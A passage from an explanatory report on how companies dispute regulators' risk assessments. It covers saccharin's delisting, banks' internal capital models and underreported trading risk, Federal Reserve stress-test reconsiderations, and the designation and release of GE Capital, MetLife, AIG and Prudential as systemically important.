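Suppose the leachate contains 0.5 milligrams of a metal per liter and the safe limit in drinking water is 0.01. With a dilution factor of 100, the well water contains 0.005 milligrams per liter and the waste passes. A larger volume of the same waste is diluted less. If the factor falls to 40, the concentration is 0.0125 and the waste fails, although its chemistry hasn't changed. So when the EPA grants a petition, it usually limits the annual volume and requires further testing to check that the waste stays the same.

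### Saccharin and the evidence titanium dioxide lacks

The saccharin case shows that a company can use evidence to win an argument about mechanism. Rats that ate large amounts of the sweetener developed bladder tumors, and the US National Toxicology Program listed it as a likely human carcinogen in 1981. Researchers later found that high doses of sodium saccharin form a solid in rats' urine that injures the bladder lining, and tumors can develop as the lining repeatedly grows back. Human urine has a different composition, and monkeys that received saccharin for about two decades showed no such damage.

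The National Toxicology Program removed saccharin from its list of carcinogens in 2000. A trade association for makers of low-calorie foods then petitioned the EPA, which took saccharin off its hazardous waste lists in 2010. A regulator would need new evidence to classify saccharin as a carcinogen again, but might need only a better explanation to do the same for titanium dioxide.

Titanium dioxide manufacturers have identified differences between rats and people, but they have not identified a step in the mechanism that is absent in people. In 2017, ECHA's committee said it had no adequate lifetime cancer study in a second species and almost no data on how inflammation in human lungs changes with the amount of dust.

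## Companies' own calculations of their risk

In the disputes described so far, firms supplied evidence and an agency or committee worked out the risk. Large banks do part of that calculation themselves. They estimate how likely their borrowers are to default, and the estimate helps set how much capital the bank must have. Capital is funding from a bank's owners and its past profits, so it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The requirement works like a risk classification in which each loan gets its own weight.

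### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

The first international capital rules, Basel I, sorted assets into a few broad categories, each with a fixed risk weight. A loan to a solid manufacturer required as much capital as a loan to a struggling one, so banks had an incentive to choose the riskier borrower, which paid more interest. Banks also knew much more about their borrowers than the categories reflected. Basel II therefore let a bank use its own models if its supervisor approved them. Plosser and Santos's *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* explains that the risk weight then depends on three estimates: the borrower's probability of default, the share of the loan the bank would lose in a default, and the amount the borrower would owe when it defaulted.

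The Basel formula for company loans turns these estimates into capital:

*capital = amount owed × share lost in a default × (default rate in a very bad year − average default rate) × maturity factor*

A "very bad year" is one so bad that only one year in 1,000 should be worse. The formula calculates the default rate for such a year from the bank's estimate for an average year, using a fixed assumption about how much borrowers get into trouble at the same time. It subtracts the average rate because banks are supposed to cover ordinary losses with money they have already set aside. The maturity factor raises the requirement for longer loans.

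Take $1 billion of company loans with two and a half years left to run, on which the bank would lose 45 percent in a default:

| | Default rate in a very bad year | Maturity factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank estimates 2% average defaults | 19.0% | 1.20 | $92 million |
| Bank estimates 1% average defaults | 14.0% | 1.26 | $74 million |
| Basel I fixed weight, any estimate | – | – | $80 million |

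Halving the estimate saves $18 million, about a fifth of the capital. That is enough to support another $244 million of similar loans.

A supervisor can't easily tell which estimate is right. If the portfolio has 500 equal loans, the lower estimate implies five defaults in an average year and the higher one implies ten. But defaults cluster in recessions, so several good years with five defaults each would be weak evidence for the lower estimate.

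### German loans and the default rates that followed

German banks moved to model-based regulation one loan portfolio at a time. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2014) uses this gradual change to compare loans under the banks' own models with loans still under the traditional rules. The banks' estimates of default rates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the models defaulted more often and lost more money than the others, yet they had significantly lower risk weights.

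The financial crisis does not seem to fully explain why the estimates were too low. The new system arrived in 2007, just before the crisis, when almost any forecast would have underestimated defaults. But the crisis should also have affected loans under the traditional approach, where the estimates did not determine capital. A related study of the German credit register, *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, found no such error in the estimates for those loans.

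Banks also charged higher interest rates on the loans made under the models, which suggests that they recognized the risk when pricing loans even though their regulatory estimates left it out. Part of the gap may have a more innocent explanation. Banks may have started by moving the portfolios with the most favorable model results to the new approach. Some of those results would have been favorable by mistake, so the average estimate would be too low even if no bank had deliberately understated its risk.

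The models also shifted lending toward the large banks that adopted them. Behn and colleagues found that these banks' capital charges fell and that they expanded their lending, taking business from smaller banks that did not use the models.

### Several banks rating the same borrower

In a syndicated loan, several banks each lend part of the money to one borrower. Because the borrower is the same, safer customers cannot explain differences between the banks' estimates of its risk.

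Plosser and Santos made this comparison in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018) and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. The pattern held within individual banks over time, so it isn't only because some banks are always more optimistic. It was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a lower estimate saves more or is harder to check. In the 2014 version, they put the gap between banks' estimates at up to 1 percentage point across a whole portfolio, the same as in the example above.

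Other comparisons found that banks' estimates differed, but not in a consistent direction. A Federal Reserve study by Firestone and Rezende compared nine banks' estimates for loans that at least two of them held. The banks' default estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks were systematically above or below the median. The banks differed more consistently in how much they expected to lose after a default.

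The Basel Committee, the group of supervisors that writes the international rules, removed differences between portfolios by having 32 large international banking groups rate the same list of borrowers and exposures, most of which rarely default. The results, published in July 2013, showed "notable dispersion" in the estimates of both default and loss, according to Better Regulation, a regulatory information service. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. The committee calculated that these differences could move a bank's capital ratio by as much as 2 percentage points up or down from a benchmark of 10 percent, though most banks were closer to the benchmark. Similar exercises with trading portfolios found about as much variation.

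Banks' estimates of default risk can be expected to differ when defaults are rare. Suppose a bank has lent to 200 top-rated companies for ten years and seen one default. Its best estimate of the default rate is 0.05 percent a year, but the record is also consistent with a true rate of about 0.28 percent. Two careful banks could therefore choose estimates that differ by a factor of five.

This kind of exercise is a limited test of honesty, because the banks know that supervisors will compare their answers, and the answers don't affect how much capital the banks must hold. It measures how far their models differ, but can't show how a bank behaves when a lower figure would save it money.

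### Trading losses

Banks' estimates for their trading are easier to check because the results arrive every day. The usual measure is value-at-risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. According to slides by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, the capital charge is:

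*capital charge = multiplier × value-at-risk*

The multiplier is 3 for a bank with up to four exceptions in the past year. It rises to 3.4 at five exceptions and to 4 at ten or more. Sizova describes the bank's choice as a trade-off between a lower capital requirement now and a higher penalty later if the supervisor detects the misreporting.

A bank can gain by understating its risk even after it is penalized. Suppose its true value-at-risk is $100 million and its daily results follow a bell curve. An honest report usually leads to a charge of $300 million. If the bank reports $70 million instead, its charge starts at $210 million. Its losses will exceed the reported figure on about 13 days a year, which raises the multiplier to its maximum of 4, but the new charge of $280 million is still below the honest one. Supervisors can also demand a better model after ten such days, which may deter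 banks more than the multiplier does.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that a bank had substantially more exceptions in the quarter after its capital fell. In their first draft, they reported that a one-standard-deviation fall in capital led to three times as many exceptions. Underreporting was worst at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015), a summary of the research, concludes that banks' own measures are least informative when accuracy matters most.

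However, a few exceptions at one bank prove little. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* describes a volatile period of 65 trading days in 2025 when Goldman Sachs had two exceptions, of $153 million and $142 million. Even a perfectly accurate model would produce two or more exceptions in 65 days about one time in seven. The study by Begley and colleagues is convincing because it connects exceptions to earlier changes in capital at many banks.

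### Incentives, honest disagreement and different data

Honest disagreement should produce errors in both directions, unrelated to how much capital a bank has. The link to capital in the results on syndicated loans and trading is therefore hard to explain without incentives. The two kinds of study are still compatible, because most of the variation between banks may come from honest disagreement, while a smaller part is related to their need for capital.

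Plosser and Santos found that the estimates of banks with little capital explained loan prices less well than those of other banks. If these banks' low estimates reflected favorable private information about borrowers, they should have explained prices better. Private information still matters in some cases. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, used confidential supervisory data on syndicated loans and traced banks' disagreement about risk to differences in credit models, incentives and private information. Loans on which banks disagreed for these reasons carried significantly higher interest margins, even after accounting for the borrower's risk.

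Another possibility is that a bank in trouble neglects its models at the same time as it loses capital. Begley and colleagues address this by using a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of underreporting changes abruptly. There is no reason to expect management quality to change abruptly at the same point. Their results there support the view that the incentive to save capital causes underreporting.

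None of these studies can show that anyone set out to deceive a supervisor. A bank has to choose how many years of data to use, how to treat missing records and which statistical method to apply. It can arrive at a low estimate of its risk by repeatedly picking the defensible option that lowers its capital requirement.

The banks' case for internal models partly holds up against this evidence. The models can distinguish safe borrowers from risky ones within a category, which fixed weights can't do, and the Basel exercise found that banks' models mostly ranked borrowers in the same order. The German register study also found that lending responded more to estimated risk at banks using the models, as the designers of Basel II intended. Fixed weights can also be exploited, since a bank can fill each category with the riskiest loans that qualify. The evidence is stronger against letting a bank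 calculate its overall level of risk than against letting it rank its borrowers.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a research brief based on their German study, Behn, Haselmann and Vig favor simpler and more transparent rules. As a compromise, the Basel Committee set a floor in 2017 that stops a bank's models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the amount under standardized weights. Applied to the example portfolio alone, the floor would require $58 million in capital. It would have no effect until the bank cut its default estimate from 2 percent to a little above 0.5 percent, so it limits only extreme underestimates.

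American regulators already make large banks meet a capital requirement based on standardized weights. In 2023 they proposed ending the use of internal models for credit risk, but they did not finalize that proposal. PwC's *Our Take* (2025) reported that in September 2025 they were aiming to publish a new one around the turn of the year. Law360's *Big Banks Clear Fed Stress Tests Amid Capital Rule Overhaul* reported in June 2026 that work on the wider capital rules was continuing.

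### Asking the Federal Reserve to reconsider

The Federal Reserve's annual stress test reverses the roles, because the regulator makes the estimate and the bank disputes it. The Fed projects how much capital each large bank would lose in an imagined severe recession. It uses the bank's data but generally not the bank's models. The result sets the stress capital buffer:

*buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + one year of planned dividends*

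The buffer is the fall in a bank's capital during the stress test plus its planned dividends, both as percentages of risk-weighted assets, and is at least 2.5 percent. A bank whose capital starts at 13 percent and falls to 9.6 percent in the test, and which plans dividends of 0.7 percent, gets a buffer of 4.1 percent. The Federal Reserve (2024) adds this to a minimum of 4.5 percent and, for the largest banks, a surcharge. A bank whose capital falls below the total faces automatic limits on dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses.

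A bank has 15 days to request reconsideration and must explain its reasons in detail. Fed experts who don't work on the stress test models then check whether the results contain errors and whether each model worked as intended under the Fed's published policies. This standard is hard to meet because a bank must do more than show that a different model would fit it better. According to Banking Dive, eight banks had tried and failed since 2020 before Goldman Sachs succeeded in 2024. Hill (2025) reports in *Morgan Stanley Gets Fed Capital Buffer Break After Review* that Morgan Stanley became the second bank to succeed.

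The table gives all four of Goldman's arguments and four of Morgan Stanley's fourteen.

| Bank | Argument | Fed's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Losses from selling its GreenSky lending platform were a one-off | Accepted; removed from the input data |
| Goldman Sachs | Write-downs of certain investment entities were also one-offs | Accepted; input data adjusted |
| Goldman Sachs | The revenue model reacts too strongly to recent results | Rejected |
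| Goldman Sachs | Projected expenses should not depend on total assets | Rejected |
| Morgan Stanley | Projected losses on loans valued at market prices were too large and came too early | Accepted; milder assumptions |
| Morgan Stanley | The bank would recover more than 10 percent if its largest trading partner defaulted | Kept the 10 percent, but used the next-largest partner |
| Morgan Stanley | Losses from fraud, errors and lawsuits should reflect its business and controls, not its size | Rejected |
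| Morgan Stanley | Much of its staff's pay would fall automatically in a recession | Rejected |

Goldman Sachs (2024) first complained broadly that the increase in its buffer did not reflect changes in its business. The Federal Reserve lowered the buffer from 6.4 to 6.2 percent on the narrower ground of two accounting entries, according to its *Response to request for reconsideration of The Goldman Sachs Group, Inc.'s preliminary* (2024). The model projected future expenses from recent ones, so the one-time cost of selling a business had raised projected expenses in every quarter of the hypothetical recession.

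Morgan Stanley's buffer fell further, from 5.1 to 4.3 percent, which reduced its required capital by $800 million for every $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. Morgan Stanley (2025) reported a capital ratio of 15.0 percent, against a total requirement of 11.8 percent after the change. It would have met the old requirement too, but the lower one gave it more room to pay shareholders.

On the loans, Morgan Stanley argued that the projected losses implied a jump in credit costs almost ten times the largest quarterly jump on record. In its *Response to request for reconsideration of Morgan Stanley's preliminary stress capital buffer* (2025), the Federal Reserve agreed that its model had not worked properly for this unusual portfolio and adopted lower loss assumptions based on historical data from Morgan Stanley and other large banks. This fits awkwardly with the Fed's stated policy of not adjusting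 projections for individual firms, although the policy allows exceptions when a supervisory model is unsuitable.

Morgan Stanley's argument about its largest trading partner succeeded, but for a reason the bank hadn't given. The Fed leaves certain governments, development banks and clearing houses out of this part of the test, and it decided that the partner, whose name it redacted, resembled them closely enough to leave out as well.

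The dispute over operational losses (fraud, errors and lawsuits) comes closest to the case for internal models. The Fed projected industry-wide losses of 0.88 percent of assets, and Morgan Stanley said its own experience did not justify that rate. The Fed answered that its model covers the whole industry and isn't meant to capture each firm's controls. This approach is reasonable because the largest operational losses are rare, so a bank's record without one is weak evidence that it will avoid one, just as a short record without injuries is weak evidence that a device is safe. However, a bank with better controls gets no credit for them in this calculation.

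Only banks that object to their buffers start this process, and they don't object that the buffers are too small. Suppose the Fed's errors are equally likely to put a buffer half a percentage point too high or too low. If successful requests correct every buffer that is too high, the average buffer ends up a quarter of a percentage point too low. American Banker's *Fed lowers Morgan Stanley's stress capital requirement* reports that Governor Michael Barr joined the unanimous vote on Morgan Stanley but said he looked forward to the Fed also adjusting requirements "when they are too low".

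### Publishing the models

Banks had long complained that they couldn't see the calculations they were contesting. Morgan Stanley had to base its argument about loan losses on its own understanding of how the Fed's model worked. In December 2024 industry groups sued to open up the process. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later agreed that the program had lacked "any meaningful appeals process", according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025).

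The Federal Reserve invited public comment on its stress test models and on planned changes to them in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). According to PolicyRisk's *Fed to Spill Secrets on Bank Stress Tests* (2025), the Fed proposed to publish full documentation every year, including equations, coefficients, assumptions and known limitations.

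While it collected comments, the Fed ran the 2026 test mostly on the previous year's models. It also kept existing buffers in force until 2027 (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr (2026) dissented, arguing in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* that public comment was making the tests stagnate and had frozen the buffers "at outdated levels". The freeze did not necessarily help the banks. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that their combined capital fell in the June 2026 test by the smallest amount since 2020. New buffers would therefore probably have been lower on average.

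Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed adopted the final rules on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one, with Barr again opposed. According to Bao (2026), in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report from the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the Fed will take comments every year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models. From 2028 it will base each buffer on the average of the two latest tests. It expects the changes to reduce the yearly volatility of requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level.

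Averaging alone could explain a reduction of that size. When a new result replaces the one from two years earlier, the average moves by only half the difference between them. For the same reason, a bank that has become much riskier will see only half of the increase in the first year.

Publication helps banks most with the arguments that the Fed has been rejecting. The Fed can reject a request for reconsideration because a model worked as intended, but a bank can argue in a public comment that the model should work differently. If the Fed agrees, the model changes for every bank. This may already be happening with Morgan Stanley's 2025 complaint that the Fed projected the bank's fairly stable wealth management income as if it behaved like more volatile investment banking fees. The Fed found no error, but with the final rules it asked for comments on changing its model of noninterest income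 to reflect differences between banks' businesses.

Publishing a stress test's model can help banks game the test. Suppose the model projects losses of 6 percent on one type of loan and 3 percent on another, but both would actually lose 4.5 percent. A bank that moves $10 billion from the first type to the second cuts its projected losses by $300 million without becoming any safer. If other banks do the same, they will all hold more of the loans whose risk the model underestimates.

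Supporters of disclosure reply that examiners will watch for changes in banks' portfolios and make sure that the banks hold enough capital, according to GARP (2026), a professional association for risk managers. Examiners could catch a sudden move of $10 billion, but they are less likely to catch a gradual one, because a bank can usually give an ordinary business reason for it. Barr also expects the reform to produce overly optimistic projections, partly because the Fed will choose less conservative models. The comments the Fed receives may push it that way. For example, six industry groups submitted a joint letter through SIFMA (2026) and its partners, while few members of the public have the time or knowledge to answer a technical argument about loan losses.

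Under one of the final rules, banks with large trading operations will face two sudden market shocks in the test each year instead of one, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. Morgan Stanley had complained that the single shock in 2025 favored banks that happened to hold unusual positions on the test date. The change makes the test harder to game, because a bank that arranges its trades to profit from one shock will gain nothing if the other hurts it more.

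## Shrinking the risk or disputing it: four US financial companies

A large bank stays under Federal Reserve supervision regardless of its models' results, but a nonbank financial company can leave by losing its designation. The Financial Stability Oversight Council has designated four nonbanks, often called systemically important financial institutions (SIFIs): the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric. All four had lost the designation by the end of 2018.

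| | Designated | Released | Change in total assets | Main ground for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016, by the Council | −52% | Sale of businesses and safer funding |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016, by a court | About −20%, through a later spin-off | Errors in the Council's reasoning |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017, by the Council | About −10% | Smaller market exposures and a new analysis of policyholders |
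| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018, by the Council | +17% | A new analysis of policyholders |

### What the Council had to show

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the Council designate a company because of the harm its financial distress could do, or because of its size and activities alone. The Council used the first ground for all four companies.

In its published reasons for releasing GE Capital, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016) explains how it interpreted that ground. "Material financial distress" means that a company is in imminent danger of insolvency or default. A threat to financial stability means a disruption of lending or markets severe enough to do "significant damage" to the broader economy. The Council therefore assumed that the company was failing and examined how the harm would spread.

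It relied mainly on two channels. In the exposure channel, the company's lenders and trading partners lose money and get into trouble themselves. GE Capital, for example, had borrowed $43 billion through commercial paper, short-term debt that investors can decline to renew within weeks. Many of the lenders were money market funds, which aim to keep each share worth $1. If GE Capital's paper became worthless, a fund with 2 percent of its money in it would be worth 98 cents a share, and its investors might rush to withdraw.

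In the asset liquidation channel, the company has to raise cash quickly and sells so many bonds or loans that their prices fall. Other firms that hold similar assets then lose money, even if they have never dealt with the company. For the insurers, the main concern was that policyholders would cash in their life insurance and annuities (contracts that pay a regular income, often in retirement) all at once.

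### GE Capital sells half its business

GE announced in April 2015 that it would sell most of GE Capital. The following March, GE (2016) submitted evidence that consisted largely of completed transactions. Total assets had fallen from $549 billion to $265 billion, and commercial paper from $43 billion to $5 billion. Loans to American consumers had fallen to zero.

The Council accepted this evidence and reviewed each channel. GE Capital had disposed of about $272 billion of assets since 2012. Its total short-term funding had fallen 86 percent, from $98 billion to $14 billion, so a panic among lenders was much less likely to force large asset sales. Money market funds no longer held its commercial paper. In June 2016 the Council voted unanimously, with one member recused, to rescind the company's designation, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight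 Council Announces Rescission of Nonbank Financial Company Designation* (2016). Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew, who chaired the Council, said the decision showed that designation was "a two-way process".

The company had been meeting officials about its plans since early 2015. The Federal Reserve also postponed some of its new requirements until 2018, which the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, called a kind of "suspended designation". GE Capital therefore avoided paying to comply with some rules that would soon have stopped applying to it. It is harder to say how much of the change designation caused, because GE gave business reasons for the sales, including good market conditions and the belief that other owners would value the assets more.

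GE Capital's completed sales were strong evidence because anyone could check them and because they addressed the harms the Council had named in 2013. But some of the risk moved elsewhere. The largest disposal, Synchrony, left with $87 billion of assets and continued lending as a separate company. GE also took over or guaranteed nearly all of GE Capital's debt, so investors now depended on GE. The Council noted that this support would help only if GE was not in trouble at the same time as GE Capital.

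That condition soon failed. In January 2018 GE disclosed that GE Capital would have to add about $15 billion over seven years to the reserves for old insurance policies it had kept, while GE's power business was also doing badly. No wider financial disruption followed, which somewhat supports the Council's decision.

### MetLife goes to court

MetLife disputed the risk from the start. It met the Council's staff 12 times, submitted more than 21,000 pages and had a hearing, but the Council designated it by nine votes to one. MetLife sued, and in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer threw out the designation for three main reasons.

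The first issue was the likelihood of distress. The Council's 2012 guidance had grouped its factors into six categories. The Council meant three of them, including debt levels and dependence on short-term funding, to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress. In MetLife's case it used all six only to assess how the company's distress would affect others, and said it did not have to consider how likely distress was. Collyer held that this was a change of policy. An agency may change its policy if it admits the change and gives good reasons, but the Council insisted that nothing had changed.

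Her second reason was that the Council had never estimated the damage. It added up what others had at stake in MetLife and wrote that they "could sustain losses". Investors held $30.6 billion of securities backed by MetLife's funding agreements. At a hypothetical recovery rate of 60 percent, they would lose about $12 billion if MetLife failed, but the Council declined to apply any recovery rate. It also refused to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral because, it argued, lenders who seized the collateral would sell it and push prices down. The concern about forced sales is fair, but the Council had not estimated those sales either.

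Third, the Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The statute requires the Council to weigh any other "risk-related factors" it considers appropriate. The Supreme Court had held a year earlier, in *Michigan v. EPA*, that an agency directed to regulate where "appropriate and necessary" must consider cost. Collyer applied that ruling to the Council and reasoned that cost was related to risk because billions of dollars in new expenses could make MetLife more likely to fail.

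This third reason seems the weakest. The Federal Reserve had not yet written its standards for insurers, so nobody could estimate their cost with much confidence. Many such standards would also require insurers to hold more capital or cash, which makes failure less likely.

Lew defended the Council's approach to likelihood. According to American Banker, he said its duty was to address "very low probability events", since the failures of AIG and Lehman Brothers would also have seemed highly unlikely before 2008. But a regulator can assess likelihood without requiring it to be high:

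*yearly benefit of designation = cost of a failure to the economy × yearly chance of failure × share of that chance that supervision removes*

If a failure would cost the economy $1 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, supervision that removes a fifth of that chance is worth $200 million a year. Prudential put its own extra compliance costs at $135 million a year, so designation would be worthwhile on these numbers. If the chance is 1 in 2,000, the benefit falls to $100 million a year and designation is not worthwhile. Lew was right that a remote risk can justify supervision, but whether it does depends on the likelihood of failure, as Collyer argued. Nobody can reliably tell a chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000.

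Collyer found that the Council had departed from its guidance and left out a relevant factor. She did not rule on most of MetLife's other arguments, and her decision did not establish that MetLife was safe. As with the titanium dioxide judgment, the Council could in principle have reached the same result with better reasons. Cornelius Hurley, a law professor at Boston University, told American Banker that the Council could simply redesignate MetLife with a fuller explanation.

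The government appealed Collyer's ruling but dropped the appeal in January 2018 under a new administration, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning. By then MetLife had spun off much of its American retail insurance business, and the Council never decided whether the smaller company would still have qualified for designation.

### AIG and the policyholders who might withdraw

AIG, which had received a federal bailout of about $182 billion in the financial crisis, did not contest its designation in 2013. The Council kept the designation after reviews in 2014 and 2015. In the next review, AIG twice got more time to respond. On November 1, 2016, a week before the presidential election, it told the Council that it was not contesting the designation. In July 2017, with a new administration in office, it asked the Council to remove it.

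The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Notice and Explanation of the Basis* for its decision on AIG gives two kinds of reason. The company had cut its debt, derivatives and securities lending, and had sold an aircraft-leasing company and a large mortgage insurer. The Council had also reconsidered how many policyholders would withdraw their money if AIG were failing.

The reductions were real, but most of them came before the designation. J. Christopher Giancarlo, who headed the derivatives regulator, gave figures in his statement supporting release, which the Financial Stability Oversight Council published with those of other members:

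| AIG's liabilities | 2007 | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities lending | $82 billion | $8.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Net derivatives | $18 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion |

About 93 percent of the fall in AIG's securities lending and 88 percent of the fall in its derivatives had happened by 2012, the year whose figures the Council used to designate the company. *Deregulating AIG Was a Mistake* (Gelzinis, 2017) opposed the release but accepted that AIG was much smaller and less complex than at the height of the crisis. That comparison is little evidence of what had changed since 2013.

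The new analysis of policyholders therefore mattered more. AIG still had a large amount of annuities and life insurance that customers could cash in on demand, and the Council still called this risk "material". A simplified calculation shows why the withdrawal rate is so important:

*forced sales = policies open to withdrawal × share withdrawn − cash and easily sold assets*

A hypothetical insurer with $100 billion of such policies and $30 billion of cash and easily sold assets would have to sell $30 billion of other assets if customers withdrew 60 percent. The same business wouldn't have to sell any if they withdrew 25 percent. The Council now thought that surrender charges and other disincentives would keep more customers from leaving, and it cited past behavior as evidence. It blacked out AIG's actual figures as confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. The FDA, by contrast,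 must base a reclassification on public evidence.

The vote was six to three, with one member recused. Martin Gruenberg, chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, objected that AIG's assets had fallen only marginally and that its liabilities were as easy to withdraw as before. He also thought the historical evidence was a poor guide, because it came from much smaller insurers that had failed in calmer markets. Richard Cordray, head of the consumer finance regulator, contrasted AIG with GE Capital, which had deliberately shrunk its business and reduced its risks.

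Melvin Watt, the housing finance regulator, dissented on legal grounds. He said the Council should also have decided whether AIG's size and activities could be a threat even if it was not in distress, though he did not dispute the finding about distress. He also thought the vote had failed, because release requires two-thirds of the voting members "then serving" and only six of ten had voted for it. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, then the chair, ruled that the recused member did not count, which made the vote six of nine, exactly two-thirds. A majority upheld the ruling.

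The count mattered because the law requires a two-thirds vote of the Council both to designate a company for supervision and to release it. An evenly divided Council therefore leaves a company's status unchanged. A company needs the support of only four of the ten members to avoid designation, but once designated it needs seven to be released.

### Prudential grows and still loses the label

Prudential contested its designation in 2013 and lost by seven votes to two. *The Last SIFI*, a critical essay by Kress in the Stanford Law Review, cites the Council's own data showing that Prudential's assets had since grown by 17 percent, its derivatives by 37 percent, and its repurchase agreements, a form of short-term borrowing against securities, by 45 percent. The Council still released Prudential in October 2018, mainly because the Council now expected fewer policyholders to withdraw.

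Kress, a former Federal Reserve lawyer, criticizes all three pieces of evidence for this new estimate. The first was the rate at which AIG's customers withdrew in 2008. But the government rescued AIG that September, so the figures don't show what customers would have done without a rescue. The second was a group of insurers that failed in the early 1990s, but they were small and markets were stable at the time. The last was a model from the credit rating agency A.M. Best, whose analysts cited no specific data to support its assumptions. The Council acknowledged the limits of the first two comparisons but still relied on them. Kress points out that it could have built its own model and tested a severe case.

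The Council was also inconsistent about SRISK, an academic measure of how much capital a firm would lack after a severe market fall. Prudential had the third-highest SRISK among American financial companies, behind Citigroup and Goldman Sachs. The Council replied that the measure did not suit the long-term business of insurance, but a year earlier it had cited AIG's low SRISK as a reason to release AIG, which is also an insurer. The objection may be sound, but it should then have applied to AIG as well.

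One relevant change was a 2014 New Jersey law that gave the state's insurance regulator power to supervise Prudential as a whole group. The lack of such supervision had been a key reason for the designation. Kress responds that supervision is of little use without clear authority to set capital and liquidity rules for the parent company, and that New Jersey had not tried to set any in four years. The law was an improvement on 2013, since a regulator that can see the whole group may spot trouble earlier, but it was much weaker than the capital and liquidity standards that designation allowed the Federal Reserve to impose.

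### New facts or a new standard

Kress concludes that the Council released Prudential because its new members disagreed with the old ones, and that doing so was illegal. In 2012 the Council had said its annual reviews would "focus on any material changes" at the company or in its markets since the previous review. Kress reads this to mean that the Council could not release a company merely because it now thought the original decision was mistaken.

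The Council has a reasonable defense. The statute requires it to release a company that "no longer meets" the legal standard, and a "focus" on changes does not rule out considering other factors. Even in the GE Capital decision, under President Obama, the Council described the relevant changes as those at the company, in its markets "or otherwise". S. Roy Woodall, its insurance expert, found the emphasis on change possibly inconsistent with the statute, which concerns whether a company could pose a threat today. J. Mark McWatters, the credit union regulator, made the same point about AIG, saying that the Council would not designate it if it were considered as an unknown "Company X". It would be odd to keep a company in a strict class because of an analysis that the regulator no longer believes. The FDA also accepts a new evaluation of old data as grounds for reclassifying a device.

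There were also good reasons to redo the analysis. Woodall had dissented from the Prudential and MetLife designations, partly because he thought a mass withdrawal by policyholders was unrealistic. Collyer had since found that the Council assumed MetLife's failure would cause severe damage without estimating that damage, and the Council's reasoning about the other insurers was similar. The AIG vote also did not split neatly by which president had appointed the members, since Janet Yellen, whom Obama had appointed to chair the Federal Reserve, voted for release.

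Some Council members, however, had come to oppose designation itself. Keith Noreika, the acting bank regulator, wrote of designating individual companies, "It is good we are getting out of that line of business". A Treasury report in November 2017 indicated that the Council would largely stop designating companies.

Changed facts explain the GE Capital decision well, but only part of the AIG decision and very little of the Prudential one. The wording of the legal test stayed the same, but the Council became much less willing to assume that policyholders would run. It was entitled to correct that assumption, but for a company of Prudential's size it needed better evidence than the cases of one rescued insurer and several small ones, and a model it could not fully examine.

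No court examined this question. Kress notes that a designated company has a strong reason to sue, while a competitor harmed by another company's release from designation would usually lose too little to justify a lawsuit. The Council could therefore expect a court challenge for overstating a risk, but probably not for understating one.

### Rewriting the guidance

The Council has since changed its guidance twice and proposed a third change. The Federal Register (2026) notice of the latest proposal compares it with the earlier versions:

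| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Individual companies | Risky activities across the market | Either | Risky activities across the market |
| Likelihood of distress | Disputed in the MetLife case | Council assesses it | No assessment | Council assesses it |
| Costs and benefits | No analysis | Benefits must justify costs | No analysis | Benefits must justify costs |
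| Damage required | "Significant" damage to the economy | "Severe" damage | Could "substantially impair" the system's support for the economy | "Severe" damage |

The Council bears the burden of persuasion for a new designation under every version of the guidance. The 2019 version increased its burden of production by requiring evidence on the likelihood of failure and the cost of supervision, in addition to the harm a failure would cause. It also committed the Council to trying other regulators first, and to designating a company only if they could not or did not deal with the risk. A company could therefore resist designation by showing that failure was unlikely, that supervision would be expensive or that an existing regulator could handle the risk.

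The 2023 guidance removed these extra steps. The Council said dropping the priority for activities would help it respond to threats from any source. A company could still argue that its failure would do little damage, but it could no longer count on the Council to weigh the likelihood or the cost.

In March 2026 the Council voted unanimously to propose restoring most of the 2019 approach, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) reports. The proposal partly meets Lew's objection about rare events. The Council would assess how likely a company is to fall into distress during a period of general financial stress, but would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely. It would use that likelihood to estimate the benefits of designation.

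The proposal would also give companies a chance to avoid designation. After a preliminary evaluation, the Council would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to address the threat, and it would generally expect them to address material risks within 180 days. A cooperative company could then reduce its risk before designation, rather than afterwards as GE Capital did, and avoid the cost of new supervision. But GE Capital needed more than a year from its announcement to its release, so a six-month deadline may lead to promises and partial fixes rather than completed sales.

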